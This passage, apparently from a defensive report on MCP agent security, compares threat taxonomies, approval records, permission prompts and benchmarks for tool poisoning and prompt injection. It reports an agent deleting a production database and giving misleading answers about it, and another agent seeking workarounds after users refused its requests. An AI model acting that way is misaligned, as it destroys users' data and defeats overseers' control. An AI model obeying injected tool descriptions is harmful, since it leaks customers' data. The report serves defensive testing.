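In the Invariant Labs experiments, "shadowing" meant that one server's text changed how the agent used another server's tool. Acharya and Gupta define "tool shadowing" as registering a tool with the same name as a legitimate one, or a similar description, to intercept its calls. This is close to what the NSA calls a naming collision, in which software chooses unpredictably between similarly named tools from different sources. Acharya and Gupta's term applies only when there is an attacker, while the NSA's also covers accidental duplicates and places the fault in how the software finds tools.

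Shen and colleagues set out partly to merge inconsistent terms such as these, but they define cross-server tool shadowing in two conflicting ways. In their summary table, a malicious server replaces another server's trusted tools "via name conflict". In the full entry, the malicious server adds instructions to the model's context, and the agent then misuses the trusted tool. In their example, no two tools share a name, and a weather server's description makes the agent copy an attacker into every email.

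An incident handler can usually tell a name collision from shadowing by checking whether the agent called the wrong tool (collision) or misused the right one (shadowing). Giving every tool a unique name would prevent many collisions but would not have stopped the weather server's shadowing.

### Rogue agents and privilege compromise

An agent can be "rogue" in OWASP's sense without an attacker behind it. In the January 2026 slides, Sotiropoulos describes an agent that becomes "misaligned or compromised" and begins to act independently. The example is an incident at Replit, a company whose agent writes software. The agent invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database and gave misleading answers instead of reporting what it had done. But the one-line definition in the same slides mentions only "compromised or malicious agents", so a reviewer who read only that line might exclude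 the Replit case.

In guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners, the term means that an attacker compromises one agent in a multi-agent system, and that agent then misleads the others and causes failures to spread. If an agent misunderstands its goal or hides its actions without any attacker involved, the guidance classes this as a behaviour risk.

The support company has only one assistant, so it cannot have a rogue agent in the Five Eyes sense, but it can in OWASP's. A compromised agent that made other agents act against their users would fit both definitions, so the two terms overlap. The Five Eyes term is also close to another OWASP category, cascading failures (ASI08), because both involve failures that spread. OWASP's draft MCP list uses "rogue" differently, for servers that employees set up without approval, which may work exactly as their developers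 intended.

In the Five Eyes guidance, "privilege compromise" includes excessive access as well as attacks. For example, it covers a calendar bot with access to everyone's meetings, even if the bot never misuses that access.

Other publishers separate having too much access from misusing it. MCP-38 has one entry for excessive permissions and another that combines privilege escalation with the confused deputy, in the sense of borrowed consent. OWASP's draft MCP list has an entry for permissions that grow over time (MCP02). Its agentic list has an entry for "identity and privilege abuse" (ASI03), which also covers impersonation between agents. In Sotiropoulos's example of ASI03, a powerful GitHub token leaks to an agent with few rights, and an attacker uses that agent to delete a private repository or make it public.

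If the support company's incident handler writes "privilege compromise" about the calendar bot, a manager may think someone broke in. Writing "excessive permissions, no known misuse" instead would prevent that misunderstanding, and the crosswalk could still link the entry to the Five Eyes term.

### Names for the parts

Matching threats between lists can also fail because publishers disagree about which part of an agent does which job. The NSA describes the MCP server as "the orchestrator", which matches each incoming request to the right tool. *MCP-DPT* places orchestration in the host, which it describes as the last point where a program can check a call before a tool runs.

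The two accounts partly describe different steps. When the support assistant books a call, the model chooses the booking tool, the host routes the call to the scheduling server, and the server finds and runs the matching function. A writer could reasonably call any of these steps orchestration. The NSA seems to use the word more loosely later, when it says that some orchestrators look up tool names in public registries, which could send a request to the wrong source before it reaches the intended server.

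The difference affects who does the work. If a contract requires someone to "log all decisions by the orchestrator", the support company could read this as the supplier's duty, while the supplier could read it as the duty of whoever runs the host. Both would be following a published source, and perhaps neither would keep the log. A crosswalk should begin with a short table that defines each part by what it does. "The program that sends the call to a server" is longer than "orchestrator", but both parties will read it the same way.

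### Checking whether reviewers agree

Reviewers may apply a definition differently even if it seems clear to its author. To check for this, the company can have two reviewers independently label the same reports using the same definitions.

Suppose that two reviewers sort 40 invented incident reports into "shadowing" and "name collision". They agree on 28, and each uses "shadowing" 21 times.

| | Second reviewer: shadowing | Second reviewer: name collision | Total |
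|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: shadowing | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| First reviewer: name collision | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| Total | 21 | 19 | 40 |

The two reviewers agree on 70% of the reports, but with only two labels, they would also agree quite often if they chose at random. Each reviewer used "shadowing" for 52.5% of the reports and "name collision" for 47.5%. If their choices were unrelated, both would choose "shadowing" for about 27.6% of the reports (0.525 × 0.525) and "name collision" for about 22.6% (0.475 × 0.475), so they would agree on about 50% by chance.

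Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.70 − 0.501) ÷ (1 − 0.501) ≈ 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These reviewers achieved about 40% of the possible improvement over chance, so the definitions leave a lot to individual judgement.

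The result also depends on how common each label is. If each reviewer had used "shadowing" 34 times, they could still have agreed on 28 reports, but all 28 would have been shadowing and none a name collision. Agreement would still be 70%, while kappa would fall to about −0.18, slightly worse than chance. A company should look at the whole table, not only at these two figures.

Forty reports is also a small sample. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.40 runs from 0.11 to 0.68, so a rewritten definition that scored 0.50 on another 40 reports might not be any better.

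The 12 disputed reports are more useful than the score. The disagreements split six each way, so neither reviewer favors one label. The reviewers probably set the boundary between the terms in different places. The company could add the question about which tool the agent called, then test the new wording on fresh reports, because the reviewers will remember the old ones.

This form of kappa assumes that each report gets exactly one label. The scheduling incident needs at least three, so reviewers should answer yes or no for each term and calculate agreement separately for each. High agreement does not make a definition useful, because two reviewers would agree perfectly if the only label were one that fits every report, such as "something went wrong".

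MCP-38, *MCP-DPT* and Acharya and Gupta's taxonomy each describe how their creators sorted attacks, but none reports how closely different people agreed when sorting the same attacks. Acharya and Gupta, for example, took attacks from 12 papers on MCP security and four broader surveys and grouped them by common theme. All three methods involve judgement, so other people might have sorted the same attacks differently. The conflicting classifications of the GitHub demonstration suggest that such differences do occur, though one case cannot show how common they are.

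### One vocabulary or several linked ones

Acharya and Gupta argue that without a single vocabulary, companies cannot systematically assess an MCP system, and nobody can properly compare defences built on different assumptions. As an example, they cite one set of tests for MCP agents with 20 types of attack and another with 17, whose categories are incompatible.

Coverage figures also depend on how finely researchers divide the threats. Acharya and Gupta calculate that no single defence covers more than 34% of the threats in their taxonomy, but a buyer cannot compare this with the coverage that Shen and colleagues report for five tools against MCP-38. Splitting a threat that no product covers into three would lower every product's coverage figure, even though the products had not changed.

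Attempts to unify the terms have so far added more terms. Acharya and Gupta present their taxonomy as the first common vocabulary for MCP security. Shen and colleagues intended MCP-38 to bring earlier definitions together, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues call OWASP's agentic list a "shared language". OWASP's list already maps to its other top ten and to a system for scoring AI vulnerabilities.

A single list would also have to divide threats in one way, but an investigator needs to know the attacker's steps, while someone buying a control needs to know which threats it reduces. A list that covered both would probably be too long for a board to use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using up-to-date taxonomies for threat modelling and name both OWASP's work and ATLAS.

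Lists take more work to maintain once they are linked. Connecting six lists directly takes 15 crosswalks, and a new edition of any list affects five of them. The support company could need only six crosswalks if it kept its own short set of plain labels, such as "server changed after approval", and linked each label to every outside list. It should not use those links to translate automatically from one outside list to another, because two entries that both overlap with a company label may not overlap with each other.

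The case for a single vocabulary is stronger for the parts of an agent and the places where text can enter it. People can check whether a sentence came from a tool's description or its result, and they need the same words to describe this whichever threat list they use. If an incident record states such facts plainly, a reviewer can later classify the incident under any list, including one written after the record.

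## Describing a tool or server for approval

An approval record for a server, like an incident record, is useful with any threat list if it states plain facts. People use the word "approval" for three different decisions, which need to be distinguished first.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting a server: may the agent connect to it at all? | An IT or security manager | Who runs the server, which version it is, what its tools do and how the supplier handles flaws |
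| Granting permissions: which data and accounts may it use? | The owner of the account or data, or an administrator | What access the server requests, what that access allows and how long it lasts |
| Allowing an action: may this call go ahead now? | The person using the agent, or an automated check | The full inputs, who will receive them and whether anyone can undo the result |

At the support company, the IT manager would admit the scheduling server, whoever looks after the staff calendars would grant access to them, and a support worker would allow a particular booking. The IT manager never sees the customer's ticket, and the support worker can't be expected to know whether the supplier fixes the server's security flaws. If the record contains only "scheduling server: approved", each of them may assume someone else checked the rest.

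The NSA separates the second and third decisions when it notes that many MCP implementations ask users to consent to account access and then to confirm each action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's confirmation.

Individual users may have little say over an agent's permissions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) distinguishes permissions that are the same for everyone who uses a product from permissions that each user can set. It compares 21 proposed systems for user-set permissions with five commercial agents and finds sizeable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

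### NIST's ways of classifying tools

All three decisions require a description of what a tool does. In January 2025, about 140 experts discussed how to classify agents' tools at a workshop held by NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published that August, lists seven approaches that participants proposed. The last column applies each approach to the booking tool.

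| Approach | Question | Booking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | What does the tool let the agent do? | Create calendar entries |
| Access patterns | Can it reach outside resources or change anything? | It writes to a calendar through the supplier's server |
| Risk | How severe could the harm be, does it last and can anyone reverse it? | A false booking is a nuisance that staff can cancel |
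| Reliability | Does the tool work, and does the model use it consistently? | Unknown until someone tries it |
| Modality | In what form does the agent use it? | Text |
| Monitoring | What can the company observe? | The calls, but not what the supplier does with the data |
| Autonomy | How much can the agent do without the user? | It books only after a member of staff confirms |

The supplier could describe what the tool does once for all customers, but it could not do the same for risk because, as NIST points out, risk depends on how an organisation deploys the tool. For example, a false booking matters more to a hospital than to the support company.

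The participants did not settle on one approach, and some suggested combining several. NIST developed two of the approaches into short taxonomies. The first divides tools into perception tools, which let a model read its surroundings, reasoning tools, which help it plan or calculate, and action tools, which change something. These three groups contain 11 types. For example, calendars belong to "software extensions", a type of action tool. The second taxonomy classifies tools by whether they can only read, can write within limits or can write freely, and by whether they work in a trusted or an untrusted environment.

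"Trusted" is the hardest of these labels to apply. NIST gives a coding agent in a trusted repository as an example, but in the GitHub demonstration a stranger could post an issue in a repository the user owned. An approver should ask who can write to a place as well as who owns it.

NIST argues for a shared vocabulary mainly because it would help people pass on information about tools. A developer could tell the companies that build on its agent what the tools can and cannot do, and outside researchers and users could report flaws by type of tool. The support company would benefit if its supplier's documentation, its own approval record and a later incident report all described the booking tool as a software extension with limited write access. This description would not cover threats, which are in the separate threat lists.

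### What published tools do

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorted 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 into the perception, reasoning and action groups. About 67% of the tools were for software development and other IT work. Action tools made up 36% of the total, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. The number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

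The download figures cover only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers and omit remote servers like the scheduling supplier's. They count each installation as a use of every tool on the server. They are better evidence of what developers are trying out than of what agents routinely do.

General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or run any code, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. They are hard for approvers to assess because nobody can list everything they can do. One sentence can fully describe a booking tool, but a browser tool can do almost anything its user can do on the web. An approver can learn more about such a tool from the accounts it is logged in to and the sites it can reach than from its description.

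Stein had a language model label the tools. Human experts agreed with 81% of its perception, reasoning and action labels but only 72% of its general-purpose and narrow-purpose labels, so a company should define "general purpose" and "narrow purpose" carefully before using them in a form.

A company could have a model fill in part of the form, but should check the result. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a model read the names, descriptions and schemas of tools and label each tool by its consequences, such as spending or deleting. In a simulation where users had banned a type of action, the model's labels let through 14% of the tools that the ban should have stopped. Yan used ordinary descriptions, and a supplier who writes misleading ones might get even more tools past a ban.

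### An approval record for the scheduling server

The record below is invented, but published guidance supports each field.

| Field | Entry for the scheduling server | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Source and version | The supplier runs it on its own machines; version 2.3 on the day of review; copy of the full tool list attached | Australian Signals Directorate: keep an allow list of tools and versions. NSA: keep an inventory with versions, patch history and known concerns |
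| Data read | Free and busy times in the call-back calendar; customers' names and phone numbers | NSA: group tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle |
| Actions possible | Create, move and cancel call-backs | NIST: type of tool, and limits on writing |
| Reversibility | Staff can cancel a booking; nobody can take back details sent to the supplier | Australian Signals Directorate: classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility |
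| Identity used | The assistant's own account, with access to one calendar | Australian Signals Directorate: give each agent a separate identity and the minimum permissions |
| Untrusted text admitted | The supplier's tool descriptions and error messages; booking notes that customers may have written | NSA: treat every tool's output as untrusted input |
| Threats considered | Instructions in the booking tool's description (MCP-10 in MCP-38); harmful change after approval (MCP-16); a ticket that causes false bookings | Australian Signals Directorate: model threats with current lists such as OWASP's and ATLAS |
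| Conditions for renewed review | Any new tool, parameter, permission or web address; any change to a description; any new use; otherwise after six months | NSA: approved servers can gain capabilities or data access without a new prompt |

The "data read" field is easy to fill in too narrowly. The server receives whatever the model puts in the tool's parameters, so if a booking tool has a free-text "notes" parameter, the model could send anything in its context, including another customer's complaint. The approver could ask the supplier to remove that parameter, or have the host leave it empty.

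The reversibility field also needs a separate answer for each effect of an action, because a single "yes" would hide any effect that can't be undone. For example, cancelling a call-back restores the calendar, but the supplier still has the customer's phone number.

Each entry should include the approver's evidence for it. "The supplier states that it deletes phone numbers after 30 days" is weaker evidence than "we tried to open a second calendar with the assistant's account and could not", and a later reader cannot tell the supplier's claim from the test result if both are recorded as bare facts. Test results can be attached to the threats they concern.

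The identity field separates the server's permissions from those of the person who set it up. If the support manager connects the server with a personal account because it is quicker, the record will show that the scheduling supplier can see the manager's whole diary. Seeing this may prompt someone to create a separate account for the server.

### Approvals that go out of date

A record can become wrong because the company changes something. Hou and colleagues use "configuration drift" for small, unintended changes that build up until a system no longer matches its original security settings. Suppose an administrator opens all the staff calendars to the scheduling server during a busy week and forgets to close them. The server has not changed since it was approved, but the "data read" field is now wrong. The Five Eyes agencies advise checking permissions at every request, which prevents the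 stale "allow" decisions that come from checking only at startup. These checks would not catch the calendar change, because the new permission is genuine.

The supplier can also change the server, and a hostile change of this kind is called a rug pull. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry. In 40.6% of cases, a description or destination had changed while the identifiers stayed the same. Many of these changes are probably harmless, such as a reworded description. The 370 servers that moved to a different host under the same registry name deserve more attention, because MCP does not notify installed clients of such moves. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so an approver cannot use it to see whether a tool has changed.

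Tools often change once a server is in use. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the published versions of 515 servers and found that developers had modified or removed 54.6% of the original tools by the latest version.

An update can give a tool more power without breaking anything. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes such an update to Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its command tool accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, so the update would have passed a compatibility check. But a company that had written its command restrictions for one shell could no longer be sure what they allowed.

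Ameur and colleagues then checked whether eight products, including software kits, agents and a security scanner, ask for approval again when an approved tool starts to accept more kinds of input. They found none that does, but for two of these, Claude Desktop and Cursor, they had only documentation, which did not settle the question. The support company therefore has to detect such changes itself.

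### How people respond to permission prompts

Asking the user to confirm each action is meant to catch what earlier approvals missed, but this works only if the prompt is informative and someone reads it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. Prompts typically show a command but not its effect on the user's files, so a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script also authorises whatever the script contains.

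People also stop reading prompts when they see too many. This is called consent fatigue or, in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, approval fatigue. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 agent users, three said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The approval rate alone proves little, because most prompts concern safe commands, so Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

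The testers were not working on their own projects and may have had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Even with these caveats, the gap is wide enough that an approver should not count on staff to stop a dangerous call late in the day.

Yan obtained better results with a different task, in which 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time. They distinguished between actions, since 30 of the 34 participants in this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly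 that the user was travelling.

Yan's study used only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language with the data, recipient or amount involved. The descriptions or the small number of prompts could explain why these participants did better than Anthropic's testers, but the people and the dangers also differed, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for reading private data, spending, sending and deleting. The rules were meant to spare them repeated decisions, but 114 of the 140 were "ask me". When the assistant then asked about actions beyond the request, they approved 66.8%. Overall, this group blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of these actions than the group that decided everything case by case. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment, so the size of the difference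 is uncertain.

In a third group, a model selected which actions to refer to the user. It referred all seven excessive actions, but participants still approved 46.1% of them. A check that only refers difficult cases to a person will be no better than that person's judgement at the time. Anthropic's check instead blocks an action first and lets Claude look for a safer alternative.

A company can use such a check and still follow the Five Eyes agencies' advice if it decides in advance which actions always need a person's approval. The support company might require a person to confirm before the assistant mails an address for the first time, and leave routine bookings to the check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

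When users see fewer approval prompts, the wording of each one matters more. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing whether the user could recover from an action and giving stronger warnings when they could not. For the scheduling server, a support worker would learn almost nothing from "Allow create_booking?" A better prompt would be "Book a call with this customer for Thursday at 3 pm and send their phone number to the scheduling supplier? You can cancel the call, but the supplier will keep the number."

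Refusing an approval prompt also has limits, because it blocks one call without changing the agent's permissions. One practitioner in the same study refused several requests, and the agent kept trying other ways to do the task. If staff repeatedly refuse the same kind of action, the administrator should remove the permission for it.

### The cost of reviewing every change

The simplest way to handle tools that change is to approve them again after every change. Suppose the support company has approved 48 tools, each with a 5% chance of changing in any month, independently of the others. The chance that none changes in a given month is 0.95^48, or just over 8.5%, so at least one tool changes in about 91% of months. On average, 2.4 tools change each month.

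In practice, tool changes are not independent, because a supplier usually updates several tools in one release. If the 48 tools came from 12 servers with four tools each, and each server's tools always changed together, the chance of at least one change in a month would fall to about 46%. The average would still be 2.4 changed tools a month, so the company would have more months without changes but about the same amount of work over a year.

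The 5% is invented, but measured rates are close to it. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found that 11.9% of server records in the official MCP registry changed within 30 days, as did 3.3% of the short descriptions in those records. The tool descriptions that a model reads are separate and may change at a different rate. The most active 5% of servers produced 61% of the changes.

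Bharti recommends rechecking a server's description as soon as it changes and reviewing everything periodically. Rechecking only the servers that change most was found to work poorly. A company that rechecked the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed next. Most servers had no past description changes to rank them by, and new servers had no history at all.

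Ameur and colleagues calculated how many approvals different rules would require across 604 releases of 39 servers over 21 months. Approving a tool again after any change to its definition would take 2,004 approvals, or about 51 per server. Requiring approval only after changes to the input schema would reduce this to 1,197. Their own rule, which requires approval only when the new schema might let the agent do something the old one did not, would take 645. New tools would add 907 approvals under every rule.

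The last rule saves the most work, but it ignores descriptions, so it would have missed the changed description in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration. Ameur and colleagues say they designed it for a different threat. For a company worried about both threats, a quick review of the other changes makes more sense than none. If a full review takes four hours, fully reviewing all 2.4 changes a month takes 9.6 hours. If about a third of changes need a full review, as in Ameur and colleagues' data, and someone spends ten minutes comparing the old and new text on each of the others, the total falls to about 3.4 hours.

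Fixing the version avoids most of these reviews for a local server but offers less protection with a remote one. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent the same inputs to tools on 16 servers and found that the results of seven tools had changed, although no server's recorded version had. It did not establish whether any of the changes were harmful. The support company can save the scheduling server's tool list and compare it at each connection, but it would also have to repeat a few standard bookings to notice when a tool's behavior changes and its description stays the same.

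These replies can be combined into rules that depend on what has changed.

| Change to the scheduling server | Response |
|---|---|
| New tool, parameter, permission or web address | Suspend the affected tool and repeat the full review |
| New wording in a description or schema | Compare the old and new text before the model reads it |
| New version number, same tool list | Read the supplier's notes and repeat the standard bookings |
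| No visible change | Repeat the standard bookings each month and the full review every six months |
| New use within the company | Update the record and reconsider the permissions |

The first two responses need software that can hold back a changed tool until someone has reviewed it. Ameur and colleagues built a prototype that sits between the agent and a server, hides suspended tools from the model and refuses calls to them. It works with one local server at a time, so the support company could not yet use it for the scheduling server. Until its host offers something similar, the company could disconnect the server whenever the saved and current tool lists differ. Staff would have to book call-backs by hand while it is disconnected.

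## Turning a threat definition into a test

The approval record for the scheduling server lists hostile instructions in the booking tool's description as a threat the company has considered. A tester has to find out whether such instructions would work on the support assistant. The record specifies where the instructions would appear, but not what else the attacker controls, which version of the assistant to test, what counts as harm or how many times to try. Two careful testers could answer these questions differently and report opposite results under the same threat name.

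### A specification for the booking tool

The tester should settle the answers before the first attempt, because it is tempting to redefine harm after seeing the results. The specification below is invented.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Which threat? | MCP-10 in MCP-38, version 1.0: instructions in a tool's description |
| Who is the attacker? | The scheduling supplier, or someone who has taken over its server |
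| What do they control? | The booking tool's description, but not its results, customers' tickets or the other servers |
| What do they know? | The names of the assistant's other tools, but not the company's standing instructions |
| Which agent? | A copy of the assistant with invented customers and an empty memory; exact versions of the model, host and all three servers; the approval settings that staff use |
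| What is the task? | Booking call-backs from ten ordinary tickets |
| What counts as harm? | A customer's details go to an address that is not on the ticket, or the supplier receives more than a name, a phone number and a time |
| What is the evidence? | The logs of the test mail server and the test scheduling server |
| How many attempts? | Three per ticket for each hostile description, so 30 per description, each with a fresh copy |
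| What is the comparison? | The same tickets with the approved description |

If a customer put the instructions in a ticket instead, the tester would need a different specification, because the customer doesn't control the tool and the model would read the text at a different point.

Approval settings can reverse a test's result. *When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, assumes that the agent may run any tool it selects. If support staff must confirm each message to a new address, the same description might only lead the assistant to propose a leak, which the staff could stop. Running the test with and without confirmation would show how much the company depends on its staff to stop leaks.

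Exact versions matter because a limitation of the software can look like a defence. *MCPSecBench* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that a tool shadowing attack succeeded in only 6.7% of attempts on Cursor. The rate was low because Cursor restricted repeated tool calls within one turn, not because it detected the attack, so a later version without this restriction might be more vulnerable.

The tester should also record why an attack failed. Yang and colleagues separate refusals from execution errors, such as a missing file. In their test of indirect prompt injection on OpenAI's platform, none of the 15 attempts succeeded, but the agent didn't refuse any of them. It tried to follow the injected instructions and failed because of file path errors. If the report had given only the success rate, the agent would have appeared to resist every attack.

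### What the main benchmarks measured

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases that researchers run on several agents. Liu and colleagues' benchmark, from May 2026, is the newest of five that concern MCP directly. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also tests only tool descriptions, using tools from 45 real servers. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers every stage of a tool call, from choosing the tool to reading its result. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses longer tasks on real servers, such as financial analysis and web searches. Yang and colleagues' benchmark covers attacks on network connections and client software as well as the model's behaviour.

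| Benchmark | Test cases | Agents | What counts as a successful attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSB (Zhang and colleagues) | 12 attack types, 2,000 cases | 10 models | The attacker's goal is visible in the agent's workspace, such as an altered file | 19.74% to 60.94% by model; average 40.35% |
| MCPTox (Wang and colleagues) | 1,348 cases of tool poisoning | 20 model settings | The model requests a harmful call to a legitimate tool | 5.1% to 72.8% by setting; average 36.5% |
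| MCPSecBench (Yang and colleagues) | 17 attack types, 15 attempts each | Claude Desktop, Cursor and OpenAI's platform | The attack violates one of the researchers' security requirements | 0% to 100%, depending on the attack and product |
| MCP-SafetyBench (Zong and colleagues) | 20 attack types, 245 cases | 13 models | The log of the run shows the attack's intended effect | 29.80% to 48.16% by model |
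| MCP-TDP (Liu and colleagues) | 6 risk categories, 16 subcategories, 32 cases, 5 runs each | 8 models | The sandbox shows a harmful effect, such as a new file | 72.3% to 99.7% by model |

The newest model in any of these benchmarks is Claude Opus 4.5, which Yang and colleagues used in a February 2026 revision of their paper. The other four benchmarks tested GPT-5 or older models. None of the five shows how the leading models of late 2026 behave, so a company that uses one of those models will have to run its own tests.

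### Similar labels, different tests

Attack success rates for the same model can differ enormously between benchmarks, even when both place instructions in tool descriptions. In MSB, Zhang and colleagues call this attack prompt injection, and it succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 2.62% of cases. In MCPTox, Wang and colleagues call it tool poisoning, and it succeeded in 61.8%. The rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash were much closer, at 52.46% in MSB and 59.7% in MCPTox. A buyer who looked only at MSB would strongly prefer GPT-4o-mini, but MCPTox shows almost no difference between the two models.

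The wording of the hostile text probably explains part of the gap. Wang and colleagues took texts from InjecAgent, an older benchmark of attacks in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, the moved texts succeeded in 0.1% of cases, compared with 41.8% for texts written for tool descriptions. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the testers used unsuitable texts.

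Other labels also have several meanings.

| Label | One meaning | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | MSB: a server's author puts instructions in a tool's description | MCPSecBench: the person using the agent gives the instructions |
| Tool poisoning | MCPTox: a tool's description makes the agent misuse a different tool | MCPSecBench: the agent runs the poisoned tool itself |
| Data exfiltration | MCPSecBench: the agent reveals which tools it has | MCP-TDP: the agent uploads local files to an outside destination |

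The two definitions of tool poisoning are nearly opposite. Wang and colleagues count an attack as a failure if the agent calls the poisoned tool, because the attack is then not stealthy, although they describe this behaviour as highly risky. They report that 18.9% of failed attacks ended this way. If that share held for all 20 model settings, counting these cases as successes would raise the average success rate from 36.5% to about 48.5%. Yang and colleagues count such calls as successes and report a 100% success rate for tool poisoning on all three products.

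The booking tool's supplier could use the tool itself to collect customers' details. The specification above counts that as harm, but MCPTox would record it as a failed attack.

The data exfiltration test in MCPSecBench also had a 100% success rate on all three products. The agents had revealed lists of their tools in response to a request for them, though a board member who saw that figure would probably imagine stolen customer records.

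Researchers also calculate success rates from different totals. Wang and colleagues leave out invalid outputs, such as malformed tool calls. Suppose an agent produces 40 invalid outputs in 100 attempts, and the attack succeeds in 30 of the rest. The success rate is 50% among valid outputs but 30% across all attempts. The first rate is a better measure of the model's judgement, while the second is a better measure of how often the company would be harmed.

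### What an average can hide

An overall attack success rate combines threats that may matter to a company to very different degrees. In MSB, GPT-5's average rate was 37.17%, slightly better than the average for all ten models. Attacks succeeded in only 0.33% of cases when a malicious tool's result was made to look like it came from the user, but when a tool asked for information it did not need, GPT-5 supplied it in 98.75% of cases.

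In Zhang and colleagues' example, the unneeded information is the language model's name, which is not very sensitive. The same behaviour would be much more serious if the booking tool asked for a customer's complaint history. The company should therefore give more weight to the 98.75% result than to GPT-5's average, and repeat the test with the kind of data it needs to protect.

Averages can also combine attackers with very different powers. In MCP-SafetyBench, attacks on the host succeeded in 81.94% of cases on average, and one of them, a forged identity, succeeded every time against all 13 models. For these tests, the researchers altered the host, for example by rewriting the user's request. Someone who could do this to the support company would already control part of its software, and the model might have no way to notice. Most kinds of tool poisoning, which require only a malicious server,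 had an average success rate of 19.05%, but poisoning that redirects the agent to another tool had a rate of 70.63%.

An agent can also look safe because it is not very capable. The models tested in MCP-SafetyBench completed only 8.98% to 21.22% of their tasks while under attack, and those that completed more tended to resist fewer attacks (a correlation of −0.57). Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they turned on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode, which raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. A more capable model may follow hostile instructions more faithfully. A weak model may also fail to carry out an attack that takes several steps, which is how Liu and colleagues explain some of the failed attacks against Qwen3 32B.

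Greater ability does not always make an agent less safe. In MSB, GPT-5 completed 84.33% of its tasks, compared with an average of 56.50%, and its attack success rate was slightly lower than average. A correlation across 13 models is also weak evidence about models built later.

Zhang and colleagues combine usefulness and safety in a single score, called net resilient performance:

score = share of tasks completed under attack × (1 − attack success rate)

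GPT-5 had the highest score, about 53% (0.8433 × 0.6283). An agent that completed half its tasks and resisted every attack would score only 50%. The support company would probably prefer that agent, because staff can finish a booking by hand but cannot take back a leaked record. The company should report task completion and attack resistance separately and set a limit for each.

### Old attacks and new ones

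Testing an agent only against a benchmark's fixed attacks can badly underestimate the risk, because a real attacker can adapt to the agent. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested for agent hijacking, its term for indirect prompt injection against agents. In its results from January 2025, the baseline attacks succeeded 11% of the time and newly developed ones 81%.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in MCPTox, whose attacks they wrote from general experience and did not adapt to any particular defence. A high attack success rate on such a benchmark is good evidence that an agent is vulnerable, but a low rate shows only that the agent resisted those particular attacks.

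One way to find new attacks is to invite many people to look for them. In 2026, the center reported on a public competition with more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models, or about 19,000 per model. An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts would succeed about 19 times in 19,000 attempts. A tester who made 30 attempts would have a 97% chance of missing it.

The overall success rate in a competition is a poor estimate of the danger from one skilled attacker. Participants may submit many weak attempts before they find a text that works, and those failures lower the rate. Once they have found one, they may be able to reuse it. The successful texts would be the most useful result for the support company, because a tester could try them on the company's assistant.

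### How many attempts are enough

One successful attempt shows that a threat can cause harm. If every attempt fails, the tester still cannot rule out harm and can only calculate how high the true success rate might plausibly be.

Suppose none of the 30 attempts with a hostile description succeeds. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^30. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

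(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.095

A true rate of up to about 9.5% is therefore still consistent with the result. More attempts lower this limit, but only slowly.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper limit for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

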